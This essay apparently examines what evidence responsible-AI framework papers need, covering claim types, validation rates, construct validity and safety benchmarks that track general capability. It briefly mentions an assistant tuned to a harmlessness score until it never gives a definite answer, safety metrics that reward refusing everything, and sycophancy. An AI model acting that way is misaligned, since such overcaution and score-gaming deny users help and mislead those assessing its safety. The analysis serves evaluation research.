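# Evidence standards for papers that propose multi-component responsible AI frameworks

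## What these papers propose and how often they are tested

Responsible AI is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems safe, fair and answerable to the people they affect. It began largely with principles, and *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 80 ethical guidelines since 2016. Attention has since moved towards practice. The same paper found 938 entries in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD)'s catalogue of trustworthy-AI tools on 17 July 2025. AI-written papers now add more proposals.

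Many proposals combine several measures. A developer might check the training data, correct it for bias, train the model towards preferred behaviour, filter its output and have a person review the result. A framework paper's main contribution is a set of such stages or components that its authors want people to use together to make AI systems more responsible. They usually claim that a system that has gone through every stage is safer or fairer as a result. Whether that claim is justified depends on what they compared and whether anyone else would get the same result.

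### What counts as a framework paper

The word "framework" covers several kinds of document. Barletta, Caivano and colleagues (2023), in *A Rapid Review of Responsible AI Frameworks*, sorted documents called frameworks into abstract principles, concrete guidelines, tools that check or support compliance, and those that fitted none of these categories. *POLARIS* (2024), a paper on guiding developers of trustworthy AI, reports that 46.1% of 138 such documents offered principles, 29.6% guidelines and 9.2% tools. Only 5.7% covered every phase of software development. Ribeiro, Rocha and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Effective AI Governance*, read nine reviews of the field and found that few set out mechanisms an organisation could act on.

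A statement of principles names the values a system should respect, such as transparency or privacy. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, call this the "what" and use the "how" for governance frameworks, which assign roles and set procedures. Experiments can't test a principle, but they can test the claim that following a framework will improve the system.

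A single tool does one job or a few related ones. AI Fairness 360, for example, is a software library for detecting and reducing bias in data and models. A large enough toolkit can be hard to distinguish from a framework, but looking at what each paper claims can help. A toolkit paper claims that each function works, while a framework paper also claims that the combination works.

Companies must obey a regulation such as the European Union's AI Act whether or not anyone has shown that obeying it makes their systems safer. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) lists the Act in a table with three voluntary schemes, including the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and marks only the Act as binding. A framework proposed in a paper has no such legal force. The claim that it "aligns with" the Act is about legal duties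 and is not evidence of results.

Catapang's own paper proposes a framework with four stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. At each stage a model must pass three gates, one for measured performance and safety, one for legal and procedural compliance, and one for carbon and water use. The gates have numerical triggers, such as a difference of more than 0.1 between groups on a fairness measure. Catapang acknowledges that the paper reports no experiment. Its worked examples use made-up figures to show the arithmetic, as with a customer-support chatbot that recommends refunds to 65% of one group and 55% of another. The paper also includes a test plan, fixed in advance, for counting how often the gates block a safe release or let a risky one through. Readers won't know whether the gates work until someone carries out that plan.

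### An invented example and some basic terms

Suppose that a paper proposes a five-stage framework for an AI assistant that drafts decisions on welfare benefits. (The paper is invented, and so are all its numbers.) The stages are these:

1. Data audit: the developers search past benefit cases for errors and missing groups.
2. Fairness reweighting: they give cases from under-represented groups more weight in training.
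3. Preference fine-tuning: they train the model further on people's choices between pairs of drafts.
4. Output filter: software stops drafts that break set rules.
5. Human review: a caseworker reads each draft before it becomes a decision.

The invented paper's main result is one sentence long. With the framework, an "alignment score" rose from 0.71 to 0.84 on 500 test cases.

Each of the five stages is a component, a part that the developers could in principle switch on or off separately. The output filter is easy to switch off, but switching off the data audit would require retraining the model on the records as they were before the audit.

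The baseline is whatever the framework is compared with. Here the baseline scores 0.71, and the natural choice for it would be the same model without the five stages. An ablation is an experiment that removes or disables a component to see what it contributes. If the score stays at 0.84 without the output filter, the filter had no effect on this score while the other four components were in place.

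A reproduction reruns a study with its own code and data to see whether the same result appears. In the invented example, a second team would run the original code on the same 500 cases and check whether the result was 0.84. A replication tests the same claim with new data, code or settings, perhaps using cases from another benefits office. A result can be reproduced but fail to replicate. For example, if all 500 cases came from one town with unusually tidy records, the rerun would give 0.84 every time, but there might be no gain in another town.

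### How often anyone tests this kind of work

The most useful count is of tools, and comes from *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025). Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues searched Google Scholar and Scopus, took the top 100 papers for each combination of search terms, and added the tools that five earlier reviews had gathered. After exclusions they had 226 tools. For 82 of these, or 36.3%, they found any sign that the makers had checked the tool's usability (how easily the intended users can apply it) or its effectiveness (whether it brings the promised benefit in ordinary use). The paper also gives the number of tools without validation as 151, which is inconsistent with the 82, since 226 minus 82 is 144.

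The standard for validation was low. A pilot in a real organisation counted, but so did a test of the code or a hypothetical case study. Model Cards, a template for describing what a model is for and where it falls short, qualified because it had two hypothetical case studies. Such studies show how somebody might fill in the template, but not whether doing so improved anything. The share of tools with evidence of a real benefit must therefore be below 36.3%. Kuehnert and colleagues also recognise this problem and support an earlier call for tests of effectiveness, which Berman and colleagues made in a review of how toolmakers evaluate their work.

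However, the labels may understate how many tools have been validated, because "not validated" meant only that a tool's own documentation mentioned no validation. Outsiders may have tested the tool later. The labelling also involved judgement. Two authors independently labelled a small subset and agreed well on which stage of development a tool addressed and for whom (0.883 and 0.824 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). They report no agreement figure for the validation label, on which the 36.3% depends.

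Kuehnert and colleagues deliberately excluded frameworks, which they define as conceptual structures that guide high-level strategy. They define tools as the practical instruments that carry out parts of a strategy. So 36.3% is not an estimate of how many framework papers contain a test. Framework papers probably do not do much better, but this is a guess based on five linked components being harder to test than one.

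Two other inferences are better supported: authors who assemble a framework from published tools will often include some that were published without evidence, and good evidence for each part would not show that the whole framework works. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and Chouldechova of a child-abuse hotline, where staff members made different decisions from the same algorithmic output. A model can pass every fairness check while the people who use it still treat families unequally. Only two of the validated tools cover the whole process from first idea to monitoring. They are the US Government Accountability Office's accountability framework, which counted as a tool despite its name, and Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist. Both consist largely of questions for people to work through.

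*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) comes closer to covering framework papers. It reviews attempts to build responsible AI into MLOps, the engineering routines by which organisations train, release and monitor machine learning models. The reviewers found 2,590 records in six databases. After removing 459 duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, they read 455 papers in full and kept 29. They found 11 more by following citations and four by checking the accepted papers of ten conferences, workshops and tracks held in 2026, for a total of 44.

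The two reviewers excluded 426 of 455 papers at the last stage, and they often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 when two people agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree, was 0.43 for titles and abstracts and only 0.28 for full texts. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all papers fall into one category, which may partly explain these scores, and the reviewers settled their conflicts by discussion. Still, another pair could easily have ended up with a different 44 papers, so a percentage calculated from this set would deserve little trust.

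The general pattern is more reliable than any percentage. Nirujan and colleagues graded the maturity of each study's evaluation, from conceptual frameworks and prototypes through benchmark experiments and case studies to evaluations in deployment. Several papers had strong prototypes or controlled experiments, but few showed that a mechanism had worked over a long period in a production system. Nirujan and colleagues describe this grading as interpretive, since what one paper calls a "case study" another may call a "deployment". Their inclusion criteria probably made the field look more mature than it is, because they excluded papers that didn't give enough detail for others to replicate the design or the evaluation.

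Some of the 44 studies examine what developers do rather than propose anything. One of these, by Foalem and colleagues, examined 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. The developers mostly logged ordinary technical information such as training metrics, and rarely logged fairness measures or results for subgroups. Someone checking a year later whether a fairness component had helped would often have no records to work from. Human oversight, the fifth stage of the invented framework, is also covered in little detail. Many authors in the review say that people should check the system, but fewer say who does it, when, or how well it goes.

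In medicine, Alami and colleagues screened 10,175 records and found 19 frameworks for governing AI in health systems, six of which came from primary studies. They scored each framework from 1 to 7 on several qualities, using an adapted version of an instrument for appraising health-system guidance. Fourteen scored 3 or less for the methods used to develop them, and 17 scored 3 or less for implementability, which covers matters like cost and likely obstacles. These scores measure careful development and full reporting, not whether patients fare better in a hospital that adopts the framework.

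A framework can receive low scores and still be in daily use, as a case from Duke University Health System shows. Duke's ABCDS framework has checkpoints that a predictive model has to pass. Alami and colleagues gave it 2 out of 7 for methods and 2 for implementability. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) reports that the framework already governed 52 models when its authors published it. This shows that a large hospital system can operate the checkpoints, but showing that they make the models safer would require a comparison.

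Other papers have begun to test their frameworks. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) piloted its framework on two real AI systems in different organisations and interviewed experts about it. Two systems is a small sample, but a pilot can reveal problems that a hypothetical case will not. Such evidence remains scarce in healthcare, where *From Algorithm to Policy*, a survey of research from 2016 to 2026, separates frameworks that describe governance from studies that evaluate it and notes that little is known about how hospitals implement the requirements of the EU AI Act.

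### What the invented result leaves open

The invented paper does fairly well by these standards because it reports a measurement. If the alignment score is the share of test cases that the assistant handled acceptably, the rise from 0.71 to 0.84 means that the number of acceptable drafts rose from 355 to 420 out of 500. Even on this favorable interpretation, a benefits agency would need answers to many questions before relying on the paper.

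- What does the score measure, and who or what assigned it? A draft can be courteous, well organised and wrong about whether the claimant is entitled to the money.
- Which system scored 0.71? It could be the same model with all five stages switched off, or an older and weaker model that almost anything would beat.
- How far would the two scores move if the authors trained the model again, or drew another 500 cases?
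- Which components produced the gain? Preference fine-tuning might account for all of it. Fairness reweighting might even have lowered the score while something else made up the loss.
- Did caseworkers correct the drafts before the scoring? If they did, 0.84 is partly a measure of the caseworkers. If they did not, the test covered four stages and the paper claims credit for five.
- Did any of the 500 cases, or close copies of them, reach the developers or the training data beforehand? That would be leakage, and it would inflate the score.
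- Whose drafts got better? A net gain of 65 could mean 65 repaired drafts and no new mistakes, or 100 repaired and 35 newly spoiled, with the spoiled ones concentrated among, say, claimants with disabilities.
- Have the authors released enough code and data for someone else to obtain 0.84?
- What happens in a working office? A caseworker with a long queue may approve drafts that the same person would have questioned in a study.
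- Is 0.84 good enough? On the friendly reading 80 drafts in 500 are still unacceptable, and a wrong refusal can leave a household without income while it appeals.

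## Listing the claims and the evidence each one needs

A paper's claims determine how many of these questions a reader has to ask. If the paper claims only to describe five stages, the choice of baseline hardly matters. If it claims that the assistant is ready for a benefits office, nearly every question on the list matters. So it makes sense to start by listing the claims.

To list a paper's claims, a reader copies out every statement in the abstract, results and conclusion about what the framework is or does, splits any sentence that makes two claims, and labels each claim as one of the six types below. All three parts need reading because the wording can change between them. For example, a score that "rose on our test set" in the results may become "safer AI" in the conclusion. Both versions should be listed because they need different evidence.

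### Six types of claim

A coverage claim is about what the framework contains, such as a claim that it "addresses all stages" of development. A usability claim is that the intended users can apply the framework easily. An efficacy claim is that it produces its intended result under test conditions, and an effectiveness claim is that it causes that result in ordinary use. An attribution claim is that a result occurred "because of component X". An adequacy claim is that the resulting system is good enough for some purpose, usually "safe enough to deploy".

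| Type of claim | Typical wording | Least evidence that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Addresses all stages" | A list matching each stage to a component, with enough detail for a reader to carry it out |
| Usability | "Easy for teams to adopt" | Intended users trying it on a realistic task, with their mistakes reported |
| Efficacy | "Reduces biased outputs" | A comparison of the same system with and without the framework, on a measure chosen beforehand |
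| Attribution | "Because of component X" | A comparison in which only component X changes |
| Effectiveness | "Makes deployed systems fairer" | A comparison of outcomes in ordinary use that can rule out other causes |
| Adequacy | "Safe enough to deploy" | Evidence about the stated use, a justified limit on acceptable harm, and an argument connecting the two |

The last column lists the minimum evidence each claim needs. Evidence that meets this minimum may still be weak, but no amount of the wrong kind of evidence can support a claim. For example, satisfaction reports from a hundred users can't replace an efficacy test.

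Claims about usability, efficacy and effectiveness are the easiest to confuse. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) separates them with an example in which laboratory participants follow a tutorial and use a software toolkit to explore a dataset. If the computer and data resemble those they use at work, the session is decent evidence that people like them can operate the toolkit. It is much weaker evidence that the toolkit changes the AI systems their employers build, because someone who uses the toolkit to find a problem at work still has to persuade colleagues to act on it.

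Berman and colleagues suggest identifying what an effectiveness claim depends on by writing out a theory of change, a chain of statements about how using a tool leads to its goal. In their example, a template for documenting datasets will lead developers to train models only on suitable data if the people who create a dataset record its relevant characteristics and if other practitioners read that record before choosing the dataset. Either condition can fail separately. A study in which volunteers fill in the template tests part of the first condition but not the second. A framework with five stages will have a longer chain, with more conditions that could fail.

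Efficacy and attribution claims need a fair comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) is about trials of AI tools, but much of its advice carries over to frameworks. It recommends that researchers fix their criteria before collecting data, check that the control group did not use the AI, and avoid bundling the AI with a better interface, which would make it unclear which of the two helped. The same problem arises if one team of developers receives a framework, a week of training and an outside adviser, while another team receives nothing. If the first team builds the fairer model, the training or the adviser may account for the whole difference.

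Adequacy is different because measurement alone can't establish it. A test might find a serious error in 3 drafts out of 100. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what happens to the people who receive those drafts and how easily they can get the error corrected. A paper that calls a system adequate therefore needs an argument as well as a measurement, and the fullest form of that argument is a safety case.

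### Asking authors for the list

Readers have to compile this list themselves because authors rarely supply one. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, require a claim inventory from anyone who makes a safety claim about the most capable general-purpose models. For each claim, authors would state its scope, name the materials a reader would need to evaluate it, choose one of three disclosure levels for those materials, and note the main uncertainties.

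The scope statement covers which version of the system the authors tested, in what environment, and with which surrounding parts in place, such as monitoring or escalation to a person. It also covers what might differ in deployment. The item about surrounding parts is especially useful for a framework paper. The invented paper, for example, would have to state whether caseworkers had reviewed the drafts before the scoring.

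Vishwarupe and colleagues also give a rule for telling descriptive claims from normative ones. A descriptive claim reports what a model did, such as its score on a benchmark. A normative claim is a judgement that the model is safe enough or that its developers have reduced a risk sufficiently. Under the rule, a claim counts as normative if the paper's abstract, conclusion or policy implications argue for a deployment decision, the crossing of a threshold, or the adequacy of a safeguard. For example, "The model refused 94% of harmful prompts" is descriptive on its own, but it becomes part of a normative claim if the authors use it to recommend releasing the model. They then need to defend 94% as a standard.

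Vishwarupe and colleagues' sample inventory, for an imaginary paper on weapons-related requests, shows how listing claims can keep them from going beyond the evidence. One entry says that 90 days of monitoring suggested no escalation in incidents. They label this as context and rule it out as a reason for release. They call this "right-scaling", which means weakening a conclusion until the available evidence can support it. Another entry mistakenly says that training "reduces" the refusal rate from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. Mistakes like this are easier to spot when a claim is listed with its numbers.

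This proposal applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation or to tests for dangerous capabilities, so most framework papers would fall outside it. Extending it to them is reasonable, since a hospital or a benefits office may act on a framework paper too. The proposal is a position paper, and nobody has yet shown that inventories make published claims more accurate. The work involved is modest, as Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a full inventory may take several hours.

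### Which claims toolmakers have tested

Berman and colleagues wrote the best historical survey of what evaluations of responsible AI tools tested. Between October and December 2022, they gathered 243 tools from earlier reviews and a keyword search of a large computing archive. They dropped 98, including 35 formulas or algorithms too basic for practitioners to use directly, 17 high-level frameworks or sets of principles, and 15 purely conceptual proposals. From the remaining 145, they picked 27 tools described in 37 publications.

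They chose the 27 to cover different kinds of tool, makers and stages of development. Fifteen came from industry and ten were software toolkits. A sample like this is good for finding patterns but not for estimating how common they are. Because of the exclusions, it also provides little direct evidence about framework papers.

Most evaluations tested usability, largely through small qualitative studies in laboratory settings. Nine publications described workshops and seven gave worked examples. Only four discussed effectiveness directly, and only two of those studied it. One studied a workshop guide in a classroom, and the other studied a guide in a series of pilot workshops. Of the remaining two, one asserted that its tool had a "societal impact" and the other observed that usability measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

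The usability studies were worth doing. In one, almost half the participants could not correctly interpret what a model had done from the tool alone, which a toolmaker needs to know before release. But authors sometimes claim more than such studies support. Many described their tests as "realistic" or "real world", but the tests often involved one person working alone on a public dataset, such as income records from the 1994 US census. Some researchers recruited only within their own company, and others recruited computer science students.

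Usability can work against effectiveness. Many of these tools exist because the usual ways of building AI don't produce fair or accountable systems, but their makers tended to judge them by how smoothly they fitted into those practices. A checklist that takes two minutes and never delays a release will probably score well with developers, but it may not change what they build.

No later survey seems to have repeated this exercise. Kuehnert and colleagues came closest, but they checked only whether a tool had been validated, not what the validation tested. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and found that only two ran controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. These counts suggest that evidence of effectiveness is still rare. They don't measure how toolmakers evaluate tools, though,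 because the studies were about how people in companies do this work, a subject that interviews suit.

Researchers can test more than usability without enormous resources. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) tested "sticky stories", which aim to engage practitioners who are not already champions of responsible AI. Participants tried to identify harms with these stories, with baseline stories or with no stories. This is an efficacy test because it compares results under controlled conditions. Two months later, the researchers asked participants whether they had discussed responsible AI with their peers. This follow-up provides some evidence about ordinary work, though the researchers accept that lasting change may take years to measure.

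### A vision and a case study

Two framework papers, one with no data and one with a year of it, show why the presence of data is a poor guide to whether a paper's claims are justified.

*FAIRTOPIA* (Vakali and Dimitriadis, 2025) proposes using AI agents as guardians of fairness. A planning agent would oversee data preparation, an action agent would oversee the model, and an optimising agent would oversee deployment. All three would use a knowledge base about human and computational biases and revise their plans until the system met its fairness goals or ran out of attempts. People would step in where the agents' checks called for it. The paper contains no implementation, dataset or experiment.

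The paper mostly presents its framework as a proposal, with "Envisioning" in the full title and "we envision" and "we propose" throughout. It accepts that a system entirely without bias may be infeasible, replies to three objections, and calls for shared benchmarks and more research. Its claim that the framework monitors every stage of the AI pipeline has enough support for an outline, because each stage has an agent assigned to it.

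The paper also claims that the algorithm "will resolve current AI fairness bottlenecks" and that the approach "minimizes fairness risks". These are efficacy claims, and nothing in the paper supports them. When Vakali and Dimitriadis answer the objection that agents are still experimental, they cite a forecast that a third of enterprise software applications will include them by 2028. That is a reason to expect agents to spread, but it doesn't show that these ones would improve fairness. The printed algorithm also has a faulty stopping rule. It continues while the system misses its goals *or* attempts remain, so it would never stop on a task whose goals were out of reach. The fault is easy to fix, but it's the kind that a first implementation would reveal. Changing a few verbs, such as "minimizes" to "is intended to reduce", would bring the paper's claims roughly in line with its evidence.

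*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) makes stronger claims. It measures "explainability debt" as the share of a system's decisions for which no available explanation reaches a set quality threshold. It has seven instruments for tracking this debt, forecasting it, finding its causes and reducing it. The evidence comes from one unnamed fraud-detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day. Over twelve months its debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23, while its accuracy stayed at about 98%.

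If the figures are right, they support the descriptive claim that a team can calculate such a score every week, and that explanations can get worse by this measure while accuracy holds steady. The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that organisations govern their systems better with TRACE than without it. The method included a monthly check of whether experts found the explanations acceptable, but Pathak reports no results from it, so it's unclear whether a good score means a good explanation.

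The headline efficacy claim, that TRACE could have predicted a failed audit six months ahead, doesn't fit the paper's numbers. In week 26, the forecast was that the score would cross a limit of 0.25 in week 50. Pathak writes that the breach came in week 52, but the score that week was 0.23, below the limit. The audit took place in week 52. The reported rate of increase, 0.008 a week, is also wrong. At that rate, the score would have risen from 0.17 in week 26 to 0.25 in week 36. The tabulated scores rise by about 0.0024 a week.

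Another prominent finding is that transactions above $10,000 made up 12% of the volume but carried 78% of the debt, or 0.18 of the overall score of 0.23. These transactions had a debt score of 0.62, so at 12% of the volume they would contribute only 0.07. The weekly samples deliberately included extra large transactions, but this doesn't explain the discrepancy. Large transactions would then make up about 47% of the sample and contribute 0.29, which is more than the whole score.

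Pathak also claims that the forecasting instrument is effective, writing that an organisation using it would discover a problem on its dashboard six months before the auditors arrived. Early in the paper, Pathak attributes the audit failure to nobody measuring explainability. According to the methods section, however, TRACE was running from launch, and the timeline includes a forecast alert in week 26, an automatic escalation in week 39 and a remedy from TRACE's own list in week 42. By that account, the organisation was warned and acted, but the score still rose from 0.19 to 0.23 before the audit went badly. This case gives no reason to think that TRACE works, though one case can't prove that it doesn't.

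Pathak acknowledges that the study covers a single domain and that the results may not generalise. The more serious problem is that the numbers don't support the conclusions even for this one system. *FAIRTOPIA* reports no numbers, but it describes its own evidence more accurately than Pathak does.

### The case for publishing untested ideas

If every framework paper had to contain a test, *FAIRTOPIA* would not have been published, and some researchers would consider that a loss. In *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*, Greenberg and Buxton (2008) argued that their own field, human-computer interaction, had come to demand user tests out of habit. An early design is a sketch, with gaps that its makers already know about. If they test it as though it were nearly finished, the results will be bad and may kill a good idea. Testing this early may also lead them to polish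 the first design when they should be comparing it with others.

Their examples are strong. In 1945, Vannevar Bush described Memex, a machine for following links between documents. He never built it, but it inspired hypertext and the World Wide Web. Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad of 1963 shaped computer graphics without any user evaluation, and would probably have done poorly in one. Berman and colleagues summarise a related complaint by Olsen about research on user interface systems. He argued that the practical limits of usability experiments make them a poor fit for complex systems, but researchers run them anyway because they believe publication depends on it.

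Greenberg and Buxton also explain why a compulsory test may provide little evidence. Authors who need a positive result tend to look for a situation that favours their design, and they will probably find one. A better test is one the design could easily fail. By that standard, a framework paper with a token experiment may be no better supported than one with none.

These are good reasons to publish untested proposals, but they don't justify claiming results for them. Bush could describe Memex without reporting that it had made anyone's research faster. Greenberg and Buxton refuse to accept "hand-waving and slick demos" in place of evaluation. At a minimum, they want authors to criticise their own design by explaining why they made each choice, what else they considered, what problems they expect and what should happen next. Catapang's paper, with its plan for a future test, comes close to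 this.

The historical examples are also biased, since they are the untested ideas that succeeded, and the failures are harder to list. A responsible AI framework can also do harm that a sketch of a drawing program can't. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that unvalidated tools can create a false sense of assurance. An agency that adopts an unproven framework may stop looking for problems it would otherwise have found. An untested framework therefore deserves publication, provided its authors word its claims as proposals in the abstract as well as in the limitations section.

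### Sorting the invented paper's claims

Suppose the abstract and conclusion of the invented benefits paper contain the six claims below. The claims and the evidence are also invented.

| Claim in the invented paper | Type | Evidence in the invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| "Covers the full life of the system" | Coverage | Descriptions of five stages, ending with human review |
| "Easy for developers to adopt" | Usability | Comments from the four people who built it |
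| "Raises alignment from 0.71 to 0.84" | Efficacy | Two scores on 500 test cases |
| "Fairness reweighting drives the gain" | Attribution | None, because all five stages changed at once |
| "Claimants receive fairer decisions" | Effectiveness | None, because no office has used the assistant |
| "Ready for use in benefits offices" | Adequacy | The rise in the score |

The coverage claim is slightly too broad, since none of the five stages deals with monitoring after release. "From past records to the caseworker's decision" would be accurate. The evidence for the usability claim comes from the wrong people, because the four builders know the framework better than any future user will. A better test would be to ask a few developers from another agency to apply it and report where they got stuck.

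No evidence supports the claims about reweighting and about claimants. They could stay in the paper as hypotheses ("we expect reweighting to account for much of the gain"), so that other researchers know what to test. The authors have to remove the claim of readiness or defend it separately. By Vishwarupe and colleagues' rule, keeping it also changes what the efficacy claim is for. The 0.84, which would otherwise only describe a test result, becomes the case for letting software draft decisions about people's income, and the authors would need to explain why it is high enough.

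The remaining claim, efficacy, is the only one supported by a measurement. A careful version would read: "With all five stages in place, the assistant scored 0.84 on our 500 test cases, compared with 0.71 for the baseline." This version replaces "alignment" with "scored" because the paper has not yet shown that the score measures alignment.

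## Checking what an alignment score measures

To show that its 0.84 measures alignment, the invented paper needs evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. Social scientists developed ways to check construct validity because they study things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or social class. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied those methods to computer systems that make judgements about people, and several recent studies of AI benchmarks build on it.

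### From an idea to a number

Producing a score takes several steps, each of which can go wrong. Someone defines an idea, such as fairness, and picks an indicator, which is something observable that should reflect the idea as defined. They then collect data on the indicator and calculate the score.

Fairness is difficult to define because people disagree about what it is. One well-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a tool used in the US justice system to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Angwin and colleagues found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating were equally likely to reoffend. When reoffending rates differ between groups, a system like COMPAS can't meet both standards. Jacobs and Wallach conclude that the two sides' mathematical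 arguments reflected a disagreement about values.

"Responsible AI" is just as contested. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. The ethics papers dealt largely with injustice and harms that AI already causes, and the safety papers with risks that more capable systems might bring. They used an AI model to score the papers, and it classified 95.4% as not engaging with the other field. Two framework papers could therefore both report a "responsibility" score but measure different things.

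A sound definition can still lead to a bad indicator. Some US health systems wanted to offer extra care to the patients with the greatest needs, and chose them using models that predicted which patients would cost the most. Patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients selected by one of these models were Black.

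The calculation can fail even when the indicator is sensible. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window that began when they submitted their claim. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and would then get less support.

Each part of the invented paper's score needs to go through all these steps. "Fair" might mean that similar claims lead to similar drafts, or that errors are no more common for disabled claimants than for others. Suppose raters read one draft at a time and marked whether it seemed fair. Both definitions require comparing drafts, so these raters could not have detected either kind of unfairness.

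### Four ways to check a score

It helps to check whether a score is stable before asking whether it measures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach cite Tim Clifford, a New York teacher whose effectiveness a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching rarely changes that much. Stability isn't enough, because a benchmark can give the same score every time while leaving out much of what it is supposed to cover (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

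A measure has content validity if it includes the important aspects of the quality being measured and leaves out everything else. COMPAS counts a person as reoffending if the police arrest them again within two years, which includes false arrests and misses crimes that don't lead to an arrest. In the invented example, 500 test cases with no claimants on irregular wages would leave out some of the hardest decisions a benefits office makes.

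To check convergent validity, researchers compare the score with other measures of the same quality. Sarah Wysocki, another teacher in Jacobs and Wallach's examples, received a low effectiveness score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. The comparison measure must also be sound. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those from any other tool that counts arrests, but that agreement would not reveal the fault they share.

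A score has predictive validity if it predicts related facts that were not used to calculate it. The hospital software's score fails this test because Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. For benefits drafts, a natural test is whether tribunals overturn decisions based on high-scoring drafts less often than those based on low-scoring drafts.

Consequential validity concerns what happens once people act on the score. School districts used teacher scores to decide who kept their jobs, and schools responded by teaching to the test. Developers whose bonuses depended on a harmlessness score might likewise produce an assistant that never gives a definite answer.

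Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of construct validity and treat validity as a matter of degree. A framework paper can give some reasons to believe its score is valid, though it can't be expected to prove this conclusively.

Makers of benchmarks often give little evidence that their scores measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", often lacked one. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

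Of the reviewed papers, 53.4% offered some evidence of construct validity. The standard was low, since authors only had to suggest that their design captured users' intentions better. The coding also involved judgement, and when second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, agreement was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.52. The review stops at 2024, and practice may have improved since.

### Safety or general ability

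A safety score can also rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) scored the general ability of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning, then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark followed their ranking on ability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a test of how well answers suit human preferences, 81.2% for TruthfulQA, and 82.2% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams.

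Ren and colleagues worried that a developer could train a larger model and present the result as progress on safety. Not every benchmark had this problem. Three bias tests had low or negative correlations with ability, and more capable models did worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer (a correlation of −66.8%).

Later results are mixed. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general ability, while *LPS-Bench* (2026) finds that more capable models generally behave more safely when they plan long computer tasks. A high correlation need not be a flaw, since better reasoning may prevent some accidents. There can also be good reason for a negative correlation. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may be judged less safe than GPT-2 because it could help design a weapon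 and GPT-2 could not.

The fullest follow-up is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026). They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, kept the 48 that gave usable rankings, and checked whether benchmarks for the same quality ranked the models alike. Tests of abilities such as reasoning mostly agreed, but tests of bias, refusal and safety detection often did not, and some correlations were close to zero or negative. A framework that does well on one bias benchmark may therefore not do well on another. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety tests are badly made, because a quality like bias may have several parts that vary independently.

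The accuracy score on BBQ, a popular bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning rather than bias. BBQ asks questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, after telling the model only that they often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other bias benchmarks. This matters because recent commercial releases often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

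The choice of formula matters too, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found when they tested four benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to say whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its headline metric, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

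F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Five of the 21 real models scored less than this, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. The correlation with general ability also depended on the formula. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, correlated at 0.71 with balanced accuracy on R-Judge, but at only 0.16 with the share of harmless records that a model classified as harmless.

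A framework paper can address both problems with little extra work. It can report results on a test of general ability with and without the framework, which would show whether the system has simply become better at everything. It can also report the score that a useless system, such as one that refuses every request, would get.

### What counts as a successful attack

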